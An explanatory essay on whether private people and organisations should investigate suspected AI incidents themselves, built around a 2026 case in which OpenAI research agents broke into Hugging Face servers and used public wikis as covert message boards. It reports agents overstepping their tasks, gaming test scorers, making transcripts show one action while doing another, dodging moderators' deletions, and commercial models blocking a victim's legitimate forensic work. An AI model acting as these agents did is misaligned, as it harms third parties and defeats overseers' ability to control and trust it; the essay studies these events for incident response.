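# Whether to Investigate a Suspected AI Incident Yourself or Leave It to the Authorities

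## What a private person can do about a suspected AI incident

A suspected AI incident is an event in which an AI system may have caused harm, or come close to it, and nobody has yet established the facts. The first to notice one are often private actors, which are people and organisations that have no official powers of investigation and so cannot make anyone hand over records or answer questions. A private actor might be the operator of a website that has been broken into, an employee of the company whose model broke in, or the maintainer of a piece of free software who receives an odd contribution from a stranger.

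Reports from private individuals matter because automated monitoring misses a good deal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. Many of those were presumably ordinary service failures, so the figure is only a rough guide to how harmful incidents will come to light. But the same explanation probably applies to both kinds of incident. Signs of trouble are scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build products on a model, and none of them can see everything.

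### Agents, sandboxes and transcripts

Most difficult cases involve an AI agent, meaning an AI model set up to take many actions, such as running programs or using websites, to complete a task. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar European Union definition, in which agents act with little human involvement and without step-by-step instructions, "to fulfill goals rather than isolated tasks". When a chatbot gives a bad answer, there is one question and one answer to examine. An agent reasons, uses a tool, reads or writes to its memory, gets a result from the outside world and continues, so the harmful step may come late and look innocent by itself. Agents also combine tools and data sources as they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Someone who sees a strange login or message is probably seeing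 a single step of a long sequence.

A sandbox is a test environment isolated to keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. Some sandboxes are only partly isolated, so an incident that happened during a test may still have had real effects. The *Incident Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a July 2026 test in which the sandbox kept agents away from the institute's own systems, but staff had deliberately given them open internet access. Some of the agents acted against real people and organisations without ever breaking out of the sandbox. Investigators can use sandboxes too. A member of the public who suspected that code from one of these agents was malicious opened it in a sandbox, which is about the safest way for an outsider to examine such code.

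An agent's transcript is the record of its reasoning, actions and results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Anyone judging a suspected incident wants both but usually has only one, because whoever ran the agent has the transcript and someone else has suffered the damage.

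So far transcripts seem to be fairly good evidence. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by an independent evaluation group, lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. In five of them, the deception could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents took effective steps to erase evidence from transcripts or other logs. Public traces are less dependable. During the British test, one agent edited its earlier public activity so that it looked harmless.

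### Incident, near miss and vulnerability

An incident is an event that did harm, such as a loss of data. In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to touch anything. A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not. In the most serious episode of the British test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that would allow harm, whether or not anything has happened yet. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented any harm to a customer.

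*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Replit and Copilot examples, catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events and separates real harm from demonstrated weakness. Real harm occurred in 5 of the 285 records that began as researchers' disclosures or demonstrations, and in 179 of the 202 that began as attacks in the wild or as failures with no attacker. Because the catalogue covers only what people chose to disclose, it can't show how likely any particular agent is to fail. The figures do suggest that how an incident surfaced is a decent first clue to whether it involved real harm. It would also be a mistake to look only for a hacker, since no adversary triggered 92 of the recorded events.

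Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. Perset and Aranda's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body, uses "incident" only for actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses as "hazards", along with anything else that could plausibly lead to such harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event". Laws differ in a similar way. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm, while California's "critical safety incident" includes some cases where a model deceives its developer, even if no one has been hurt.

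The wider reading is more useful to someone who has just noticed something, because an incident and a near miss can look identical in the first hour. For example, a maintainer who receives suspicious code does not know whether another project has already accepted it. With a vulnerability alone, no event has occurred, so there is usually time to tell those who can fix it and agree with them on a date for telling the public, which security researchers call coordinated disclosure. When the category is unclear, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers the broad word "flaw", which covers a problem whether or not it has caused harm yet or was intended.

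### Four positions

What a private actor can do depends heavily on where they stand.

The victim sees the damage and its own logs, often in great detail, but may not know who or what caused the damage. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, analysed more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion and still could not name the model behind it (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Cameron (2026) reported the answer a few days later in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. A victim may examine its own machines, accounts and records and shut an intruder out of them, but it generally may not follow the trail beyond its own network. It also has a duty to tell the people whose data or work it holds if they should change a password or check their files.

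Developers are in the opposite position. They hold the transcript and can tell which model did what, but they may know little about the place where the harm occurred. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its own test transcripts and found intrusions into three organisations, and that the two it managed to reach had not noticed. It is unclear when they would have found out without that review. A developer may stop its agents, search its own records and change its own test machines, but an accidental intrusion does not entitle it to go back into someone else's system to assess the damage. It has the heaviest obligations of the four because it started the agent. It should stop the activity and warn those affected, and some laws also require it to report to an authority. It also has the most awkward conflict of interest,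 because it is judging its own conduct.

An employee of the developer may see the same transcripts and may also know what managers decided to do about them. That access is granted for work, so looking through files without a work reason, or taking copies out of the building, can break a contract or the law even when the suspicion is well founded. When Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR, it specified that its employees "will be permitted to share confidential information" with the investigators, which would be unnecessary if they were already free to do so. The employee owes the employer confidentiality and, at least morally, owes people in danger a warning, and these duties can conflict.

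Outsiders are everyone else: researchers, journalists, customers and volunteers who maintain software. They see public posts, public code and what the product does in their own accounts, and many other people can usually see the same things. They may read public material and keep copies for their own use, within the ordinary limits of privacy and copyright. Their legal duties are typically light, but they should avoid making matters worse and be careful about accusing a named company or person on weak evidence. An outsider's position can change quickly. The maintainer in the British case had nothing to do with the test, yet was the person the agent was trying to deceive.

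### From keeping a record to publishing

Most of the steps a private person can take are neither investigating nor deferring, although people often frame the choice as one between those two. Deferring means passing the matter to a body with authority and leaving the next step to it. The table lists eight steps, from least to most intrusive.

| Step | What it involves | Reversible? | Combines with |
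|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a record | Saving logs, messages, dates and copies of public pages | Yes | Every other step, and best before them |
| Examine public material | Reading posts, code and published records | Yes | Every other step |
| Tell the affected party | Warning whoever may be suffering harm | No, but a correction can follow | Telling the developer and an authority at the same time |
| Tell the developer | Asking the company behind the model to check its transcripts | No, but a correction can follow | Telling the affected party and an authority |
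| Report to an authority | Handing over the facts and the evidence | Only in part: the authority may go on without the reporter | More reading and recording, unless officials ask for a halt |
| Probe actively | Testing, logging into or communicating with a system or agent | Rarely: it leaves traces and can alter evidence | The owner's permission; a poor fit with an official inquiry already under way |
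| Intervene | Blocking, deleting or disabling something | Blocking usually; deleting often not | A record made beforehand and a report straight afterwards |
| Publish | Telling everyone, including anyone who might copy the harm | No | Earlier warnings to those who can fix the problem |

Passive investigation means reading public material or one's own records, without touching anyone else's system. It remains passive even if the person spends a month reading public code. Investigation becomes active as soon as the person probes a system, logs in to it or messages an agent to learn more, so even one guess at a stranger's password is active investigation. Intervention means taking a step to stop or limit harm, and the person may learn nothing from it.

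The table orders the steps by intrusiveness, which need not be the order in which they are taken. A company with an intruder in its network will block the intruder first and keep records as it goes. The steps can also be combined. Within about a week, Hugging Face fixed the vulnerability, replaced the affected credentials, studied its logs, brought in outside specialists, reported to law enforcement and published an account, so its response is hard to classify as either investigating or deferring to the authorities.

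Unilateral action, meaning acting on one's own judgement without the agreement of officials or of others able to take the same step, is most dangerous in the last three rows. A person can discard a private record that turns out to rest on a mistake, but can't reliably recall something released to the public. In one of the incidents that Anthropic described, 15 real systems downloaded and ran a malicious software package in the roughly one hour it was online. A published account of a weakness will normally do less damage than working malware, but it is no easier to recall.

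### What a decision has to answer

Checking whether a suspected incident is real means checking both whether something happened and whether an AI system did it. The evidence for one can be much stronger than for the other. Kumar and colleagues admitted an event to their registry only if they could retrieve a supporting source and quote the passage that established it, and they held back 52 leads that failed this test. This standard is well short of proof, but a person should meet it before accusing a company.

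A victim of a suspected AI incident clearly has reason to act on it. For an outsider, that seems to depend on whether they have something that the people responsible lack, such as a saved copy of a page that has since changed. An outsider who has only an opinion about a public event has little reason to do more than pass it on.

Whether to investigate depends partly on who else can act. If twenty researchers can see the same trace and each decides alone, the one most willing to act decides for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The opposite error is to assume that someone else has already reported the incident. Asking the affected party is an easy way to check.

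Good intentions do not by themselves give someone the legal right to access a system, and neither does finding its password in public view. Someone who is unsure what the law allows can nearly always keep to their own records and public material while they get advice.

If an agent is still moving through a network, a delay of even a few hours may do serious harm. If the activity has stopped and the evidence is safe, waiting a day or two for a developer to search its transcripts does little harm. Waiting for months is riskier than it looks. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires certain logs to be kept for only six months, and an attack planted bit by bit may come to light only after those logs have been deleted.

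CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes mandatory reporting by organisations from voluntary reporting and from "citizen reporting" by the public, journalists and watchdogs. Most individuals will use one of the last two. Finding the right recipient is harder than it should be. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that many AI researchers did not know which ones existed or applied to them. Only 3 of the 12 allowed anonymity, and recipients did not pass reports on by default, so a person who finds a flaw in several companies' models may have to tell each company separately. A developer will want to know the model and its version, how the person reached it (for example, through a website or inside another firm's product) and where they were at the time.

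## How private parties investigated AI incidents in 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into other people's servers and left thousands of messages on other people's websites. Four private groups investigated. Hugging Face investigated because the agents had entered its systems, and OpenAI because the agents were its own. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to read the transcripts, and a fourth group, uninvited, found more activity by searching old public websites. All four studied the same company's agents over much the same months, so their results are fairly easy to compare. But the results are a poor guide to how often private investigation succeeds, because people who search and find nothing rarely publish.

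### Hugging Face traces an intruder

In mid-July, Hugging Face's security software flagged an intrusion that had spread through several clusters of servers over a weekend. The software uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine alerts, and it detected the intruder from a combination of signals. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyze the log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimated that this took hours instead of days.

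Hugging Face's first attempt at forensic analysis failed because the commercial models it tried, which run on their makers' servers, unexpectedly blocked its requests. The work required sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards could not distinguish a company cleaning up after a break-in from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. This kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company's systems. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model ready before they need it. That is sensible for a firm with plenty of hardware, but it would be a lot to ask of a school or a one-person software project.

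On July 16, Hugging Face published an account that correctly said an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. It had not identified the model, and wrongly suggested that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or an open-weight model that had none. Most of the agents were running an unreleased research model inside OpenAI, in a test for which the company had deliberately switched off some safeguards. An attack caused by another AI company's test going wrong leaves much the same evidence in the victim's logs as a criminal one.

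The first account of the damage was also incomplete, as Hugging Face warned at the time. It covered a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI later found that its agents had run commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

### OpenAI recognises its own agents

OpenAI had much better access than Hugging Face, and it had warnings well before the attack. According to its technical report of August 26, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a monitoring tool picked up unusual traffic. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software weaknesses, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after a shared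 server collapsed under the agents' activity, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about and informed the software's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. By July 11, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The problem seems to have been a failure to pass on information more than a lack of it. The responders in June had seen the message board, but the managers in charge of incident response were not aware of the board or its importance.

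On July 17, the day after Hugging Face published, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, there was another alert about odd account activity inside OpenAI's systems, but nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

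Either company would probably have needed much longer by itself. A server name in Hugging Face's records might have meant only that OpenAI was another victim, and OpenAI would have had to search the transcripts of tens of thousands of agents to learn what they had done with the credentials. Hugging Face probably also helped by publishing without knowing the source, because OpenAI's staff then had a reported break-in to compare with what they were finding.

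OpenAI was the only one of the four that could stop the agents. In the first hours of July 20, its staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 25, the company had halted all training and use of the research model. But its alarms covered its own systems, and the July 19 alert came only because later agents had got into OpenAI's infrastructure, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It is unclear when OpenAI would otherwise have found out.

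Anthropic searched its own test records without an alarm to prompt it, and in September it followed up with *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases. The test instructions had described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration error connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The assessment shows that a developer can reach an unflattering verdict about its own product. The main argument for giving outside investigators access is that readers otherwise have to take the developer's word for how widely it searched and what it left out.

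### Three reviewers at OpenAI

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the incident from inside the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes both the terms and the findings. The investigators were due to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits.

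The extra days mattered a good deal. On the first two visits, the reviewers worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts. The reviewers then tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Reviewers who see only what a developer has selected usually can't make this kind of check. Wijk and colleagues also admit that until the third visit they had mistaken a recurring agent name for a phase of a project. A two-day review would probably have included that mistake.

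They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% were running the unreleased research model, and the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public. Once the attack gathered pace on July 11, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined it, even though they recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their task and wrong.

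The transcripts also helped explain why the agents acted as they did. ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of its tasks are accidentally impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents stuck with such a task looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. In its report, OpenAI said they were looking on Hugging Face for material that would help with their tasks, including solutions. The reviewers concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and cared less about stealing answers. The two accounts differ in emphasis, but nobody could have told from Hugging Face's logs which motive was stronger.

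As in METR's earlier catalogue of incidents, the reviewers found no agent that had succeeded in erasing its logs. But in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, an agent had made the record show one action while it carried out another. All of these examples were small tests and easy to spot, and whenever an agent gave a reason, it was to deceive the scorer, not a human reader. More skilful alterations would have been harder to notice, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out having missed some. A transcript is still the best single source on what an agent did, but after this case it is hard to treat one as conclusive without an outside record to check it against.

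The reviewers also worried that they had not read most of their evidence themselves. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5% of the attackers, do most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, using about $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI provided free. The agents made errors that went uncaught for some time, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The reviewers spot-checked what they could and did not catch Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. The broad numbers seem fairly reliable, since they rest largely on counting and tracing messages, but the more colourful accounts of what particular agents were thinking deserve more caution.

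OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training, and how well OpenAI had handled the matter.

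OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version, apart from a general description of the terms. The reviewers wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they had marked it. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in their private report, and removed some context about how it had trained the research model. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues disclosed an arguably more serious limit. They had been conscious that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting reviewers in future, and this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment for the work, but a rule against payment doesn't remove its dependence on companies for access.

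### A message board on a German wiki

Nine days after that review appeared, four people with no access to OpenAI answered part of the question about a broader pattern. On September 4, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* at collusion.wiki with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. They had found about 18,000 posts on DSEwiki, an almost abandoned German programmers' wiki, by agents working on timed research questions. OpenAI had apparently meant these agents to read websites without writing on them, but the agents used the wiki to swap answers and ways around their restrictions.

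After the Hugging Face attack, the group tried several ways to find out whether other agents had left traces in public. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes the step that worked. The group asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of site an agent might still be able to write on despite such a restriction, and its list included early wikis. They asked a further question, and it named a particular wiki program. DSEwiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, so thousands of new ones stood out. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters story by Seetharaman and Satter, dates the discovery to late August.

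Tying the posts to OpenAI took more work. About half of the agents used names that suggested a connection with the company, and much of the traffic came from a type of Microsoft server that OpenAI sometimes rents. This was weak evidence, because anyone can sign a post "OpenAIResearcher" and Microsoft has many other customers. The wiki's public log of visitors was probably better evidence. Internet addresses related to OpenAI first appeared in it on June 21, and the agents abruptly stopped editing the next day, apart from a brief return at the start of July. On June 26, 33 addresses related to OpenAI visited the wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the report came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

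All of this investigation was passive, but it was still visible, because the wiki publishes the address of every visitor. The group warned readers about this and offered its own copy of the pages instead.

On June 2, according to Willison's timeline, a human moderator deleted some of the agents' posts because they looked like spam. Two weeks later the agents' activity increased sharply. On June 19, one of them worked out that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, told the others, and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that it would be among the last deleted. Others impersonated the site's moderators. The wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. Like Hugging Face, the operator was a victim, but had no security team and little reason to suspect an AI company's tests. Treating the posts as spam was reasonable, but it meant the public didn't learn of the episode for another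 three months.

Published totals for the wiki differ, apparently mainly because people counted different things. The group's figure of about 18,000 appears to cover everything it found, including some posts on related sites. SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 for DSEwiki alone. Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 edits there, a minimum consistent with both figures, and Willison's figure of about 13,000 covers only the week from June 16. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 names, but these are signatures, and one agent may have used several. The true number of edits is probably somewhat higher than any of these totals, because the wiki does not reliably keep very short edits and some deleted pages are permanently lost.

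### What OpenAI knew, and whom the group told

The visitor log suggests that some people at OpenAI knew about the wiki by late June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Seetharaman and Satter reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials had learned of it weeks before publication and kept it quiet while dealing with the aftermath of the attack. Four people told them that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false and said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, so it would not have belonged in a report on the attack.

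*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this a cover-up and objects that OpenAI kept the wiki out of the METR and Redwood review. The dates fit this complaint, since the agents had nearly stopped posting there four days before the agreed period began on June 26. But the starting date also has an innocent explanation, because agents first took administrator control of the shared server that day. Von Arx's group itself believes the wiki agents were probably a separate swarm from those that attacked Hugging Face.

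Even so, leaving the wiki out probably affected one answer the reviewers gave. When asked whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour, they pointed to its impossible hacking tasks, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The reviewers would presumably have wanted to consider that the agents on the wiki also pooled answers and got round their restrictions, even though they were looking up statistics and had no hacking tasks.

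Von Arx goes further and doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki episode. This is possible, but there is little evidence for it. OpenAI's staff had already seen a message board in May and again in June, and let the tests continue. Disclosure would have helped only if public attention had led managers to act when the internal warnings had not reached them.

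Before publishing its report, the group shared it only with Reuters. OpenAI asked both for an advance copy and both refused, so the company could not correct mistakes or prepare a reply. The refusal is understandable, given how long OpenAI had kept quiet. The Reuters story mentions no warning to the wiki's operator or to an authority, and it is unclear whether either received one. The operator, at least, had a better claim to early notice than Reuters did.

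The group released its data so that anyone could replicate the findings and write their own analysis. It first tried to remove all personal information. It also left out ordinary users' writing and kept only the agents' posts and the moderators' deletions.

### More sites, and OpenAI's notices

Within five days of the data's release, six sets of investigators had used it to find more sites, mostly by searching elsewhere for odd strings of text or usernames from the wiki. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, report that the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff found at least 10, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI found 18, and Von Arx's group found 23. The lists overlap, so the counts can't be added together, and Reuters could not verify every entry. Many of the sites were tiny. Fortune (2026) described a chemistry wiki,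 built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits. It also described a Vanderbilt University statistics page where the agents' requests had left one user's access key in plain view.

A volunteer group called Swarmchasers linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that much of this work lacks independent confirmation. For most of the new sites, the volunteers could read what had been written but could not tell which company was running the agents.

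A team led by the AI research organisation Transluce reported the most substantial later find on September 23. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) used a web security service's public records to trace similar activity back to at least March 6, two months earlier than anyone had reported. It also identified three attempts to break into public data providers, including an Australian government health site, and linked two of the attempts to the agents from the wiki. None of the three appeared to have succeeded, though the team warned that its records were incomplete. The same day, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. The two accounts probably overlap, and if they do, the public records showed only a small part of what happened.

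OpenAI's own search has since gone much further than outsiders could. By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies, as Zahn reported in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. That is several times as many as on the longest list outsiders had compiled, though some of the notified organisations may not have hosted a message board. OpenAI was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data, which it expected to take months, and still regarded Hugging Face as the most severe case, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

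It is hard to say how much the outsiders influenced those notices. On September 9, the man who hosts DSEwiki told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him, and OpenAI said it was already carrying out a broader review. The company had known about the wiki for weeks at least without saying so publicly, so it seems likely that the outsiders hastened the notices.

The table below measures speed from the agents' activity where the dates allow. This makes OpenAI look slower than counting from its July 19 alert would, but it is closer to what a victim would care about.

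| Route | Access | Speed | Independence | Main findings | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim: Hugging Face | Its own servers and logs | Published within five days of the first commands on its servers | Needed nobody's permission, but had its own reputation to protect | How the intruder got in, which credentials it took, and that it was an autonomous system of agents | Who ran the agents and why; the full extent of the damage |
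| Developer: OpenAI (and Anthropic, for its own tests) | Transcripts, internal systems and staff | Nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to the match, after warnings in May, June and early July | Low: it judges itself and chooses what to disclose | Which models were responsible, the chain of events, and other affected organisations | Harm outside its own systems; findings it would rather not publish |
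| Invited reviewers: METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts, the main message board and nine OpenAI researchers | Four weeks from agreement to publication | Moderate: no payment, but OpenAI set the period and could redact | The number of agents, their motives, their cooperation and the altered records | Anything outside the agreed period and questions; errors by the AI that did most of the reading |
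| Uninvited outsiders: Von Arx's group and those who followed | Public pages and visitor logs | Found the wiki about two months after most activity there had stopped, and published within weeks | High: no agreement with OpenAI and no redaction by it | An undisclosed episode, signs that OpenAI knew of it, and many more affected sites | The agents' reasoning, private systems, and often which company ran the agents |

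## When a private person has a duty to act, and when officials have the better claim

Hugging Face and OpenAI could hardly have avoided investigating in July 2026. It is harder to say whether Von Arx's group had a duty to investigate. Its members had no connection with the German wiki, and they would probably have broken no law by ignoring the agents' posts. Whether ignoring them would have been wrong depends on what people owe to strangers, which philosophers have discussed mainly through cases of rescue.

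### The duty of easy rescue

In the best-known case, from the philosopher Peter Singer, a lecturer on the way to class passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. Friedland (2015), in *Sustainability, Public Health, and the Corporate Duty to Assist*, retells the story and agrees with Singer that walking on to class would be gravely wrong. Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, give the general principle that anyone who can prevent serious harm to another person with minimal sacrifice has a moral duty to do so. This duty of easy rescue applies to everyone, whatever their job.

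Rulli and Millum accept the duty but think other medical ethicists have been careless about its limits. Many of those ethicists hold that the duty ends once the burden becomes significant. Rulli and Millum reply with the case of someone who could save a child on a railway line by pushing their expensive sports car in front of the train. Many people think the owner ought to do it. Doctors, too, must sometimes warn a third party about a dangerous patient, even when doing so breaks confidentiality and may expose them to legal penalties. If these examples are sound, a researcher can't justify staying silent about a serious danger just because a warning would take an afternoon and annoy a large company.

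It is also unclear where such a general duty stops. Malaria researchers who can cheaply treat a sick participant could just as cheaply treat the participant's neighbours. Similarly, someone who goes looking for stray AI activity may find dozens of affected websites whose owners could all use a warning. Rulli and Millum reject limiting the duty to victims who stand out, because what catches our attention depends on our psychology and gives us no moral reason to prefer one victim to another. By that reasoning, a website owner has no stronger claim to help just because the evidence from their site is more striking.

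### The Kew Gardens principle

John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann proposed a more detailed rule in *The Ethical Investor* (1972). They were writing about universities that owned shares in companies doing harm, and asked when someone who did not cause an injury must still help to stop it. Their "Kew Gardens principle" is named after the part of New York where Kitty Genovese was murdered in 1964, reportedly while 38 neighbours watched without helping (Peat, *The University Portfolio and Social Responsibility*, 1973). Under the principle, a person's responsibility depends on four conditions: the victim's need, the person's proximity, their capability, and whether they are the last resort.

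Suppose a researcher searching for something else finds a gardening club's website with several hundred recent posts that seem to come from AI agents swapping notes. The researcher has never heard of the club.

The need is slight if the posts only clutter some pages. Cleaning up would take the owner an evening or two, which justifies little more than a short message. The need is much greater if one of the posts contains a working access key, as happened on the Vanderbilt statistics page, because any visitor could use it. A stranger often can't tell how great the need is, but the owner usually can, so a stranger who is in doubt has a reason to tell the owner.

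Proximity is harder to apply, since the researcher may live on another continent. Simon and his co-authors treated it largely as a matter of knowing about the harm, and by that standard the researcher is as close as anyone. The philosopher Kamm has warned that an apparent intuition about nearness may really be about salience, which seems very likely on the web, where search engines determine what we see. But if proximity just means knowledge, people can avoid duties by not looking. The natural fix is to hold people responsible for what their position obliges them to know. That would cover a developer that never checks its agents' traffic, but not a passing researcher.

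The researcher has limited capability. They can read the posts, save copies, and write to the club and to the company they suspect, but they can't stop the agents or see the transcripts. They may well be able to log in with the exposed key and delete everything, but it seems best to count only the means a person is entitled to use, because otherwise the people most skilled at breaking into systems would have the broadest duties.

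Simon and his co-authors trusted the last-resort condition least because they thought that people in a complicated society rarely know whether anyone else has noticed a problem or can respond. The gardening club may not have looked at its site for years. The developer may already know and be keeping quiet, as OpenAI apparently did about the German wiki for weeks. The researcher can find out a good deal by asking. If the club replies and takes over, the researcher has done most of their duty, but if nobody replies, the researcher's responsibility grows.

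Peat was unimpressed with the principle, which he thought amounted to saying that anyone who can do something about an injury, when nobody else will, should do whatever they can, "no matter how futile the effort may appear". He also complained that the book relied on a metaphor where it needed an analysis of causation. This seems a fair criticism when the principle is applied to shareholders, whose connection with a company's conduct is remote. It is weaker when applied to the researcher, who has found a particular problem and can write to a particular person. But Peat's point about futility still applies to efforts that help nobody, such as a twentieth email about a problem the company has already admitted.

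### What bystanders actually do

*The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) questions the story of the 38 witnesses that lies behind the principle, and argues that it became a "modern parable" that narrowed later research. But the story also prompted an experiment that bears directly on the problem of last resort.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) recruited 72 New York University students to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom, each alone in a small room. Only one microphone worked at a time, so no student could find out how the others were reacting. The other voices were all recordings. One recorded speaker, who had earlier admitted to having seizures, began to stammer, begged for help, choked and went silent. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room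 and tell someone. In the main comparison, some students believed that only they could hear the victim, while others believed that one or four more people were also listening.

| Other listeners the student believed in | Students | Reported before the victim's microphone cut off | Average time | Chance that at least one listener reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
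| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses a formula that Darley and Latané give in a footnote. If each of *n* listeners independently reports with probability *P*, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. With five listeners and a *P* of 31%, the chance is about 84%. So five people were no more likely to produce a report than one, and the report came later. After 45 seconds, a victim with a single listener had about an even chance of having been helped, while a victim with five had no chance. The groups were too small for the differences between 84, 85 and 86% to be meaningful.

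Darley and Latané suggested that the presence of others spreads both the responsibility and the blame, and lets each person suppose that someone else is already helping. The students who stayed in their rooms still cared about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Those who thought others were listening said afterwards that this had not affected them, but the results suggest that it had. A researcher who feels sure that the thought of other readers has no influence on them should probably not rely on that feeling.

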